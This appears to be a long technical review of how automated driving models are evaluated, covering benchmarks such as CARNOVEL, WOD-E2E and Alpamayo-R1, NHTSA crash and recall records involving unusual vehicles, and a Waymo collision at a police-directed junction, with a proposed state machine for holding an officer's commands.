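The cheapest way to test a driving model is to replay a recording. The model receives the camera images and the car's recent motion, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Researchers measure the average distance between this path and the one the human driver took. This test is open-loop, because the model's output doesn't affect where the car goes. If a model makes the car drift sideways by 10 centimetres a second, its error three seconds ahead is always 30 centimetres in a replay, because every new prediction starts from the human driver's position. On a road, the drift would accumulate, and a car with 80 centimetres to spare would leave its lane after eight seconds.

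A model can do well in a replay without using the cameras. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which simply extending the car's past motion gave strong results on nuScenes.

In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the car, and the simulator calculates what the sensors would record from the new position. The other road users may still follow a script. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip company NVIDIA, describes tests in AlpaSim, a simulator built from recorded drives. In these tests, all other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. If the car hesitated, a real officer would notice and repeat the signal or walk up to the car, but a recorded officer would go on waving at the place where the original car had been.

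### Planning for the most pessimistic model

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, combined novelty detection with planning and tested the result in closed loop. They trained several networks on different random samples of the same expert driving. Network k estimates q_k(y | x), the likelihood that an expert would take path y in scene x. In familiar scenes the networks should agree, because the data leave little room for disagreement. In unfamiliar ones each has to extrapolate, and they tend to do so differently. The planner picks the path whose worst score is best:

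y* = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

The full objective also rewards paths that end near the destination. The warning signal is the variance of the scores across the networks:

u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

Suppose three networks give a fast path round an obstacle log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −9, and all three give a slow path −4. The fast path has the better average, −3.7 against −4, but the planner takes the slow path because its worst score is −4 rather than −9. The variance is about 14 for the fast path and zero for the slow one. Filos and colleagues also tested a planner that uses the average.

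The CARNOVEL benchmark runs in the CARLA driving simulator. The models learned from CARLA's built-in autopilot in a single town, then had to drive on hills, in roundabouts, through turns that were not right angles and in a busy town. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the destination without an infraction, out of 40 to 110 trips per task.

| Method | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
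|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, camera only | 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 |
| Its teacher, given the simulator's true state | 2.9 | 65.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Single imitation model | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

The camera-only method and the single imitation model had both scored almost 100% on the usual CARLA test, in which models train in one town and are tested in another, so that test was a very poor measure of how well they handle new road layouts. The ensembles did better, but still failed on more than half of the roundabout trips. Planning for the worst score was not clearly better than averaging. The 97.5% success rate that Filos and colleagues quote in their text is the result for hills alone. Their infraction rates are harder to use, because the units in the text and the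 table seem to differ by a factor of a thousand.

The test of the warning signal used 50 scenes per model that led to a crash and measured the uncertainty four seconds before it. Disagreement between networks was a useful warning, but the single model's own likelihood was not. At 40 km/h, a car travels 44 metres in four seconds, which is plenty of room to brake. However, a sample of crashes gives little information about false alarms on ordinary trips.

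The four CARNOVEL tasks are novel mostly in the shape of the road. None introduces a new type of vehicle or a police officer, and disagreement among the networks probably would not reveal an officer. If every demonstration shows cars driving on green and none contains an officer, the networks can all predict that an expert would drive on green, because they learned from the same data.

Filos and colleagues also tried a faster planner that chose from 64 typical paths taken from the training data. It worked as well as the full search in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, presumably because the 64 paths often did not include a suitable one.

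### Asking an expert and learning from the answer

In the adaptive variant, AdaRIP, an expert provides a path whenever u(y*) exceeds a threshold. The car drives that path, stores it with the scene as a new example, and updates its networks during the trip. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on separate data to allow a chosen rate of missed warnings. On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, success rose with the number of expert demonstrations. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs many examples and that the networks can lose what they learned earlier.

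The expert in these experiments was CARLA's autopilot, which responds immediately and has exact information about the simulated world. A driverless taxi would have to stop or slow down until a remote human assistant replied. Learning during the trip would also keep resetting the count of error-free encounters.

### Rare scenes collected from real driving

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published WOD-E2E, a dataset for testing end-to-end models on rare scenes from real roads. It has 4,021 recorded segments with images from eight cameras. In one sample of 6.39 million miles, automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles as rare, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that selection, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 of the sample.

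Because several responses to a rare scene can be acceptable, Waymo's raters scored three possible paths for each one. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each fault of safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. The scoring then compares the model's path with each rated path after three and five seconds:

score = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the rating, and m is the larger of the lengthwise and sideways ratios of the model's distance from the rated path to the permitted distance. At 11 m/s or more, the permitted distances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. Below walking speed they are half as large. Only the best match among the three paths counts. The final score is averaged over the two times and is never below 4.

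This measure is lenient where an officer is involved. If the best-rated path is to stand still at the stop line because an officer is holding traffic, a model that lets the car roll forward 1.3 metres after three seconds and 3.5 metres after five still gets the full score. A path whose only fault is breaking a traffic law still has a rating of 8. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the model turns right where all three rated paths turn left, and it gets the minimum score of 4.

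The best 2025 challenge entry that Xu and colleagues describe, a language-based model called Poutine, scored 7.986. If its good scenes averaged 9 and its failures got 4, about one scene in five was a failure. UniPlan, which does not reason in language, scored 7.779 and beat two of the three language models. A small network called Swin-Trajectory scored 7.543. Poutine was trained with the rater score as its reward. Xu and colleagues count this in favour of the method, but part of Poutine's lead may come from fitting the measure closely.

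The data does include officers, or at least people with a similar role. Waymo's selection rules for construction scenes include "uniformed pedestrians directing traffic", and those for special vehicles include emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over. Another category came from searching the recordings for rare objects with Gemini, Google's language model. But Xu and colleagues give each model one overall score, so a model could fail every scene with an officer and still rank first. *HERMES* (2026) has since added annotations of the rare situations to the training and validation scenes, which could help with a finer analysis.

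The selection also depends on what Waymo's software already recognises, because most rules use automatic labels for objects, tracks and predictions. If the software had labelled an unfamiliar vehicle as an ordinary car, a rule for finding special vehicles would have missed it. The test is also open-loop, a limitation Xu and colleagues attribute to the resources needed to simulate realistic sensor data.

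### Driving models that reason in language

Alpamayo-R1 takes camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then outputs a path for about the next six seconds. Its language component had learned from general images and text before NVIDIA trained it on driving. To teach it to explain, NVIDIA used 700,000 recorded segments, each labelled with a driving decision and its visible causes. People labelled or checked about a tenth, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

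NVIDIA compared the model with one that had the same training but no explanations. On difficult recorded scenes, the average path error was 0.868 metres with explanations and 0.994 metres without. These errors count only the best of six proposed paths, although a car can drive only one of them.

The closed-loop test used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The share of scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 17% (±3 percentage points) to 11% (±2). The share with close encounters with other road users fell from 4% (±3) to 3% (±2). NVIDIA describes this second drop as a 25% reduction, but it amounts to about one scene. The car drove an average of 0.50 kilometres between such events, up from 0.38. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance barely rose, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres.

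NVIDIA excluded events in which the car had strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable beyond that distance. This could hide the errors that matter at a police-controlled junction. For example, if the recorded driver waited for an officer but the model sets off at 1.5 m/s², the car is 4 metres from the recorded position after 2.3 seconds. If NVIDIA measures deviation from the recorded position at the same moment, a later collision would not count.

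The paper's list of scenarios for choosing training clips covers traffic lights, construction, pedestrians and vehicles cutting in, but not officers. When a car sets off at a traffic light, the labelled moment can't come before the light turns green, a rule that doesn't fit a car that an officer waves through on red. Annotators also discard clips with illegal driving, so one who overlooked the officer might discard such a clip. Some officers may still appear in the 80,000 hours of driving data, but the test scenes have no category for them or for new types of vehicle.

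NVIDIA also tested the model in a car in city traffic and reports that no human had to intervene, but does not say how far the car drove. The model took 99 milliseconds per decision on a powerful graphics card, including 70 to write the explanation. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds.

Newer versions are much larger. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page lists Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights the company released on 4 August 2026, at 34 billion parameters. The results on difficult recorded scenes come from a version with half a billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how the new model drives.

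### Generated scenes

Simulators built from recordings can show little beyond what the recording car passed. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data for scenes that may never have happened. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to also produce lidar data.

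Engineers can change how the simulated car drives, for example to find out whether it could have gone ahead where it originally gave way. They can also change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe the scene they want in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. According to Waymo, the scene stays realistic even when the car takes a completely different route, unlike in simulators that reconstruct recordings. If so, a test would not need a limit like NVIDIA's 4 metres.

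Waymo's examples include a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, a vehicle with furniture balanced on its roof, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. None shows an officer directing traffic. The first two examples are known vehicles in new configurations, similar to the towed pickup. Waymo has published no figures with these examples, on either how often its driving system handled the scenes or how closely the generated lidar data match real measurements. The announcement is evidence that engineers can now test such scenes, but not of how the cars perform in them.

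A scene with a police officer directing traffic would be hard to generate. The officer's gestures have to be clear to real drivers, and the other cars have to obey them instead of the lights. A generator trained mostly on ordinary traffic might produce a convincing officer but still make the cross traffic stop at red when the officer waves it through.

### Broad pretraining or plausible explanations?

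Supporters of models like Alpamayo expect knowledge from general images and text to carry over to scenes the car has never driven. Some evidence supports this. NVIDIA's explanations reduced path error by about 12% on difficult scenes but by only 5% on ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that written reasoning helped models such as Poutine benefit from additional datasets, whereas models without it gained little. However, the entries they compared also differed in several other ways.

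Critics doubt that a good explanation leads to good driving. The best evidence for their view comes from NVIDIA's own experiments with rewards, in which another AI model graded the explanations and rules checked whether the path matched the text.

| Rewarded in training | Explanation grade (maximum 5) | Agreement of text and path (maximum 1) | Path error (metres) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
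| No rewards | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| Explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| Explanation and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
| Explanation, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanations, they improved greatly, but the path matched them less often and its error grew slightly. Close encounters, however, became somewhat rarer. Also rewarding agreement between path and explanation largely corrected the problem, but the path still failed the check in roughly one case in six. In one of NVIDIA's examples from before this training, the car should have stopped and then driven on according to the explanation, but the path stopped halfway and never continued.

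An explanation can also misdescribe the scene. Before the reward training, the model described one construction site as an ordinary wet road and overlooked the barriers. General vision-language models made similar mistakes in the gesture tests.

The dispute was still open in late 2026. *Language2Drive* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether such models really follow instructions, and *LaWanle* (2026) asks why leading driving models can't make a simple turn. NVIDIA itself considers open-loop evaluation insufficient for models that reason.

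A more direct test would use pairs of closed-loop scenes that differ only in the officer's gesture. If the path changes with the gesture, the model is using the gesture to drive. If only the model's explanation changes, the explanation has little connection to the driving. A scene generator could in principle produce such pairs, but it would have to keep everything else unchanged.

Broad pretraining also makes it harder to establish that a scene is new to the model. Filos and colleagues knew that their models had never encountered a roundabout, because all the training had taken place in one simulated town. When a model has learned from a huge collection of internet videos, those videos count as development data too, and hardly anyone can list what they contain. Success on a strange scene may mean that the model generalises well, or that it had already learned from something similar. The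 difference is unimportant to a passenger, but it matters for predicting how the car will respond to a new kind of vehicle that appears next year.

### What a designed novelty cannot show

Koopman's objection that simulation tests only what someone has thought of applies to CARNOVEL's roundabouts and, less strictly, to generated scenes. Someone at Waymo had to think of the elephant, but a generator can also add details that nobody asked for, and engineers could let it produce scenes at random and search them for failures. Its output still depends on its training videos, so a model trained before e-scooters existed would have been unlikely to produce one, and even less likely to give it the right speed and braking distance.

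Someone also has to decide what the car should have done. Collisions and departures from the road are easy to count in a simulator, but counting the times the car obeyed the wrong person is hard unless the designer specified who had authority and what the gesture meant. In specifying this, the designer resolves the ambiguity that makes the scene difficult on a real street.

A car's success rate in simulation also has no fixed relation to its success rate on the road, because engineers choose the mix of simulated scenes. For example, a 95% pass rate on generated scenes of police directing traffic depends on how many include rain, two officers or an officer half hidden by a van. Recorded scenes are better in this respect because they come from real traffic, but WOD-E2E deliberately over-represents rare events, and its rules could select only events that someone had described or the software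 had noticed.

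## Crash records involving unusual vehicles

Crash records can contain failures that no test designer thought of, because nobody chooses which collisions happen on the road. But they have their own biases, because they usually include an encounter with an unusual vehicle only if it ends in contact, and the company responsible for the ADS writes the account.

### What companies report and what they leave out

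NHTSA has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires the companies it names to report crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. They must report within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed a tow, or a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user". This term covers everyone except the occupants of motor vehicles with more than three wheels, so it includes people on e-scooters and cargo bikes. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the company's vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

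A collision with a delivery robot counts as property damage unless somebody gets hurt, because the robot isn't a person. Contact that causes no damage or injury isn't a crash under the order.

Each report includes a narrative. The company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential, along with the software version and whether the vehicle was inside its ODD. A typical narrative from September 2026, reposted in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, gives the lane, the colour of the light and the parts of the cars that touched. The street names are blacked out, and the narrative omits what the ADS perceived or predicted. The Waymo vehicle was stopped at a red light when another car hit it from behind, so its predictions hardly mattered, but they would matter a great deal in a collision with an unusual vehicle.

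Narratives can also omit basic facts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,450 incidents from their narratives and compared the results with the other fields in the reports. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the narrative did not mention the airbag. Companies that omit an airbag deployment may well omit a trailer's odd shape too.

Researchers have to infer fault, and the company's wording can mislead them. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas indicated that the ADS vehicle had struck the other party, but the language model classified only 7 that way. Jang attributes this to how operators frame their narratives. Tows are also ambiguous, because operators recover any vehicle that can't resume automated driving, regardless of damage. Only the ADS vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle needed one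 in 159.

NHTSA explains in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these drive. It also warns that first reports may be incomplete, since companies must file before they have verified the information. The reports also leave out encounters in which an ADS passed an unusual vehicle without trouble, so they can't show how often such encounters go wrong.

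Recall filings give more detail, since a company that finds a safety defect in its software files a "Part 573" report describing the defect, the number of vehicles affected, the sequence of events and the remedy. But the company and the regulator may disagree about what counts as a defect. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two test vehicles of the robotaxi company Zoox after the ADS braked needlessly hard, once for a cyclist alongside and once because it wrongly expected to collide with a motorcycle riding between lanes. Zoox told NHTSA that it did not consider either problem a defect, and did not file a recall until March 2025, ten months after the agency opened an investigation.

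### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was improperly driving straight ahead in a shared center turn lane, and the pickup was angled into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo vehicle approaching from behind in that travel lane touched the pickup with its front left. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both contacts happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

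Waymo concluded that its software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle whose rearmost wheels were turned to one side. On a pickup towed backwards, these are the front wheels, which normally steer. When they are turned, the pickup stays at a constant angle to the tow truck instead of following its path. Silicon Republic's *Waymo issues software recall after two cars hit the same truck* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

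This was a known object in a new configuration, and the failure was in prediction. Waymo's filing does not give the path that the software predicted. The ADS may have expected the pickup to drive off in the direction its bonnet faced. It may instead have expected the pickup to swing back into line, as a trailer would, since Waymo emphasises the pickup's angle and its failure to follow the tow truck. The two explanations call for different training examples.

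The second collision adds little information about how common the problem was, because both collisions involved the same software and the same pickup. It does show that a fleet can repeat a mistake before anyone has time to correct it. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

Waymo (2024) reported more than 10 million driverless miles by the time of the recall. If the two contacts count as one event, the rate was about one per 10 million miles. But with only one event, the 95% range is from about one per 1.8 million miles to one per 400 million. It would be more useful to know how many pickups at a similar angle Waymo's vehicles had passed safely, but the filing doesn't include that number.

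### A bus whose front section disappeared

Some city buses have two sections connected by a flexible joint. On 23 March 2023, one of these buses pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a driverless vehicle operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes what followed. The ADS perceived both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front section from the vehicle's sensors. The bus slowed down, but the ADS calculated that the hidden front was still moving forwards and that the rear would move with it. The Cruise vehicle braked too late and hit the bus. The Robot Report gives the speed of the collision as about 10 mph (16 km/h).

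The automated driving system detected the bus and distinguished its parts, but it wrongly relied on the expected motion of the hidden part rather than the slowing of the visible one. A simpler system that treated the bus as one rigid box might well have braked in time.

The bus itself may not have been new to the ADS. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, and Cruise's software evidently had a way of representing them. The sequence of events was more unusual, with the front of the bus disappearing from view and the bus braking within a few seconds. The faulty behaviour came with a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, so the cause may have been a programming error as much as a gap in the data. Cruise reported no other collision from the same cause. It updated its vehicles two days after the crash, and the recall covered 300 systems.

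### E-scooters and delivery robots

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a recall that followed a crash with an e-scooter, though the scooter itself was not the problem. On 8 May 2025, the scooter's rider ran into a stopped, empty robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the initial collision.

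Zoox found that a vehicle standing still or moving at less than 0.5 metres a second could lose track of a person lying immediately next to it. This was a detection failure involving a person in an unusual posture and position. A pedestrian or cyclist who had fallen in the same place would have been at the same risk. Zoox stopped all driverless operations and resumed them after updating the software on 21 May. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

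The failure appeared in a crash record because the rider hit the car. If the rider had fallen beside it without any contact, the order would probably not have required a report, even if the car had then moved off in the same way.

The evidence on delivery robots is weaker. On 27 December 2024, a Waymo vehicle turning right in West Hollywood hit a Serve Robotics sidewalk robot. TechCrunch describes a video in which the robot reaches the kerb at night, backs up a little and heads for the ramp before the car hits it. A Waymo spokesperson told the outlet that the ADS had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object. Landes writes in *Waymo Robotaxi Collides with Delivery Robot in Los Angeles Intersection* that the car braked but still hit the robot at 4 mph (6 km/h).

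So the ADS detected the robot, but the label "inanimate object" also covers things that don't move by themselves, such as rubbish bins. If the software used that label to predict motion, it could have predicted that the robot would stay where it was rather than reverse off the kerb. It could also have predicted the motion correctly and braked less than it would have for a person. Waymo's statement is compatible with either explanation.

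More encounters of this kind seem likely. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) describes a rapid expansion of robots from Serve and its competitor Coco, and mentions a cyclist who suffered a head injury and a broken collarbone. The summary is AI-generated and doesn't give the number of robots, collisions or miles.

Counts are hard to obtain for other small vehicles too. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to use the narratives to identify users of "micromobility devices", a group that includes e-scooterists. They counted a person as involved only if there was contact, so if a car brakes for an e-scooterist and is rear-ended by another vehicle, the crash is not counted as involving micromobility.

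### Detected objects, misjudged motion

| Record | Was the object detected? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus, 2023 | Yes, until its front was hidden | ADS underestimated its braking |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | Apparently | ADS mispredicted its path |
| Cyclist and motorcycle, 2024 | Yes | ADS braked too hard |
| Delivery robot, 2024 | Yes | Car braked but still hit it |
| Fallen e-scooterist, 2025 | Not reliably | Car began to move |

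In most of these cases the ADS detected the object and then misjudged its motion or reacted badly. The laboratory benchmarks test detection but not path prediction. A perfect score on them would not have prevented the bus crash, because the ADS had already recognised both sections of the bus.

Ed Olson, the head of the automated-driving company May Mobility, takes a similar view. He told Tech Brew that general vision algorithms do "a pretty good job" with odd objects, and that situations that require reasoning about human behaviour are harder. His company has an interest in this argument, but the crash records are consistent with it.

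Five records are too few to establish how common each failure is. The pattern also partly reflects size, since a modern ADS is unlikely to miss anything as large as a bus or pickup. The person the Zoox vehicle lost track of was lying on the ground right beside it. Detection may therefore matter more for small, low or very close road users, even if prediction is the main difficulty with large vehicles.

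An ADS can also misjudge the motion of ordinary vehicles. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* describes this problem with a vehicle coming out of a driveway. At speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h), the ADS could make "an inaccurately confident prediction" of what that vehicle would do and be unable to avoid a collision.

A useful monitor for such cases might compare each prediction with the object's measured position a moment later. If a bus brakes at 2 m/s² and the ADS expects constant speed, the prediction will be off by 1 metre after one second, an error lidar can easily measure at short range. The towed pickup stayed at its odd angle, so the vehicles behind it probably had time to detect that it wasn't moving as predicted. The ADS doesn't have to determine whether a vehicle is unfamiliar to run this check. The check works only while the ADS is tracking the object, so it would not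 have helped the fallen e-scooterist.

### Fleet-wide crash rates and rare vehicles

The studies of whole fleets give a much more favourable picture than the individual cases. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reduced 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these incidents, which did not happen on a public road, were not really crashes or occurred while a human was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported about 22% of the rest to the police.

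Teoh and colleagues then calculated rates for Waymo alone, because other companies publish little or no mileage. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, based on nearly 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's vehicles ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did.

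Human judgement affects these numbers, and the study is a preprint. But a comparison of insurance claims, which doesn't depend on police reports, supports the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the comparison found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for the overall driving population.

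Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, and so could include other companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the ADS vehicle struck the other vehicle about 0.12 times as often as it was struck. For human drivers the ratio is 1. So the Cruise bus collision belongs to a type of crash in which automated vehicles do unusually well on average.

None of this contradicts the individual cases, and the crash rates may not include some of them. The bus and e-scooter crashes involved other companies. The pickup and delivery-robot collisions fall within the IIHS study's dates, but they were so gentle that the researchers may not have counted them as police-reportable. Jang's crash types are based on how the vehicles were moving and where they touched, so a collision with a towed pickup can fall into the same category as one with an ordinary car.

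Even a complete count could obscure a serious weakness. Suppose an ADS meets a certain unusual vehicle ten times per million miles and hits it in 1% of encounters, while human drivers would hit it in 0.01%. The ADS is then 100 times as likely as a human to hit the vehicle in an encounter, but these collisions add only 0.1 crashes per million miles. If Waymo's rate of 1.28 included them, matching human performance on this vehicle would lower the rate to about 1.18 and raise the reported advantage from 68% to 71%. Over 50 million miles, the vehicle would account for 5 of 64 crashes, less than the typical chance variation in the total.

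An automated driving system can have a good average crash record and still have trouble with particular vehicles, even common ones, as Waymo has had with school buses. The average also varies by place, as indicated by the AutoGuide headline *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*.

Even a large fleet accumulates evidence about rare vehicles slowly. Waymo's vehicles had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. If they met a pickup towed at an angle once every 10 million miles, they would have had about 17 such encounters. If they had passed all 17 without contact and their software had not changed, the chance of a collision in the next encounter could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence.

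Better reporting would fill some of the gaps in crash records. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for standardised monthly mileage by location, a single up-to-date record for each crash and a ban on redacting whole narratives. With the mileage data, researchers could calculate crash rates for more companies, but to calculate a rate for e-scooters or towed pickups they would also need the number of encounters with them. Companies could estimate that number from their own logs if the software had labelled the vehicles correctly or someone checked a sample by hand.

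## Incident records from traffic directed by police

The clearest recorded case of an ADS failing under police direction is a May 2026 collision that led Waymo to recall its software. Most other cases involved no contact, so they appear in news reports, videos and complaints from cities instead of crash reports.

### The stop signal of 8 May 2026

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news site's summary of the filing for recall 26E087, describes a collision at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. A driverless Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

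Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, together with a separate one about closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, gives a similar account from the company, in which the car followed an officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 4,488 affected vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

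A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in May probably describes the same collision. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026) reproduces it.

| Detail | Recall filing, as summarised by AutoSpies | Crash report |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 May 2026 | May 2026, day withheld |
| Place | Not named | Austin, Texas |
| Officer's signal to the Waymo car | Stop | Not mentioned |
| View of the officer | Blocked by cross traffic | Not mentioned |
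| When the car moved off | When the junction looked clear | After cross traffic had cleared |
| The other vehicle | Came from behind a large obstruction | Entered as an officer directed |

The summary and the crash report probably describe the same collision. The company, month and order of events match, and two such collisions within weeks of each other would be a strange coincidence. The match can't be confirmed because the summary doesn't include the city and the crash report doesn't include the day.

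According to the crash report, the Waymo car slowed to let the other car pass, but their front corners touched. The reported speed was 8 mph (13 km/h). Nobody reported an injury, no airbag deployed, and both cars needed a tow. Waymo marked the crash as within the ODD, so a junction under police control was among the conditions in which the company intended its ADS to drive.

If both accounts describe the same event, the crash report's narrative mentions officers but omits the most important fact, that one of them had stopped the Waymo car. Anyone reading the report in May could have taken the crash for an ordinary misjudgement of cross traffic.

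The officer probably also had information that the car lacked. At 8 mph, a car that starts braking after half a second and decelerates at 6 m/s² needs about 1.1 seconds and 2.9 metres to stop. Another car at 30 km/h covers about 9 metres in that time. If it came out from behind the obstruction less than 9 metres from the point where their paths crossed, braking on sight would have been too late. An officer in the middle of the junction could have seen it coming or already waved it on.

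### Keeping a command in force

To keep an officer's last command in force after the arm comes down, engineers can use a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state only when a listed event occurs. A minimal version for one lane, which is an illustration and not Waymo's design, has four states:

- **Lights:** no command applies, and the car follows the lights and signs.
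- **Held:** an officer has stopped this lane.
- **Released:** an officer has waved this lane on, and the car may go if its path is clear.
- **Asking:** the car stays where it is and requests remote assistance.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | An officer signals this lane to stop | Held |
| Lights | An officer waves this lane on | Released |
| Held | The officer lowers the arm or turns to another lane | Held |
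| Held | Something blocks the view of the officer | Held |
| Held | An officer waves this lane on | Released |
| Held | The officers clearly hand the junction back to the lights | Lights |
| Held | The car has had no view of an officer for 30 seconds | Asking |
| Asking | An officer gives this lane a new signal | Held or Released |
| Asking | A remote assistant confirms that the lane may go | Released |
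| Released | An officer signals stop before the car enters the junction | Held |
| Released | Something blocks the view of the officer before the car enters | Held |
| Released | The car has crossed the junction | Lights |

In the May collision, this program would have entered "Held" at the officer's signal and stayed there when cross traffic blocked the view. The car would have kept waiting once the junction cleared, because a clear junction isn't on the list of events that end a hold. A program without memory would have returned to "Lights" as soon as the officer disappeared from view. That would explain the collision, but so would a program that stored the command and dropped it too early, or one that treated the end of the cross traffic as a release. Neither account gives the colour of the traffic light.

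When the time limit runs out, the car asks for help rather than treating the delay as permission to go. Suppose an officer holds a lane for 40 seconds on average and is equally likely to release it at any moment. The probability that the hold still applies after t seconds without a view of the officer is then e^(−t/40). A 12-metre bus passing at 10 km/h hides the officer for about four seconds, after which the probability is still 90%. If a wrong crossing is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary wait, as in the earlier example of the impostor, the car would need to wait about 276 seconds before elapsed time alone justified going. Asking for help after 30 seconds is much faster, and one passing bus doesn't block the view long enough to trigger a request.

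"Stop" and "go" need different treatment when the car loses sight of the officer. An old "stop" delays the car, but an old "go" can send it into traffic that the officer has since released. Under the rules in the table, losing sight of the officer before entering the junction therefore cancels a "go". Once inside, the car should normally finish crossing, because stopping there would leave it in the path of the next stream of traffic. Cancelling a "go" also carries a risk, since the driver behind may have seen the same wave and already be accelerating.

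The hardest event for the car to recognise is the return of control from the police to the traffic lights. An officer who walks to the kerb may have finished or may be fetching a cone. The car could wait until it has seen traffic in the other lanes obey the lights for a full cycle, which might take a minute and a half. When several officers direct one junction, one may release a lane that another has stopped, so the program should link each command to the lane rather than the officer.

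An automated vehicle can retain a command and still fail to follow it if another goal overrides it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo vehicles that stopped for school buses but moved off before the buses had switched off their red lights or retracted their stop arms. In this context, the report mentions that Waymo designed the ADS to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. That goal may have competed with the requirement to wait. The stop signals could still have been visible when the vehicles moved off.

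A car can also fail to enter "Held" at all. BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn* describes a video of a Waymo car at a junction where its turn light is green but officers seem to have stopped its lane. The car moves slowly towards oncoming traffic and reverses after an officer walks up to it. The gesture experiments never tested this apparent conflict between light and officer. One video, which may be incomplete, can't establish whether the ADS missed the officers, misread them or gave the light priority.

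### The traffic break of 6 November

A traffic break creates an empty stretch of road without closing the freeway. If patrol cars lead traffic at 20 mph for three miles while the vehicles ahead continue at 60 mph, the last of those vehicles covers the three miles in three minutes and the patrol cars take nine. Workers at the end of that stretch then have six minutes to clear debris. A car that gets past the patrol can reach the workers at full speed when they expect no traffic.

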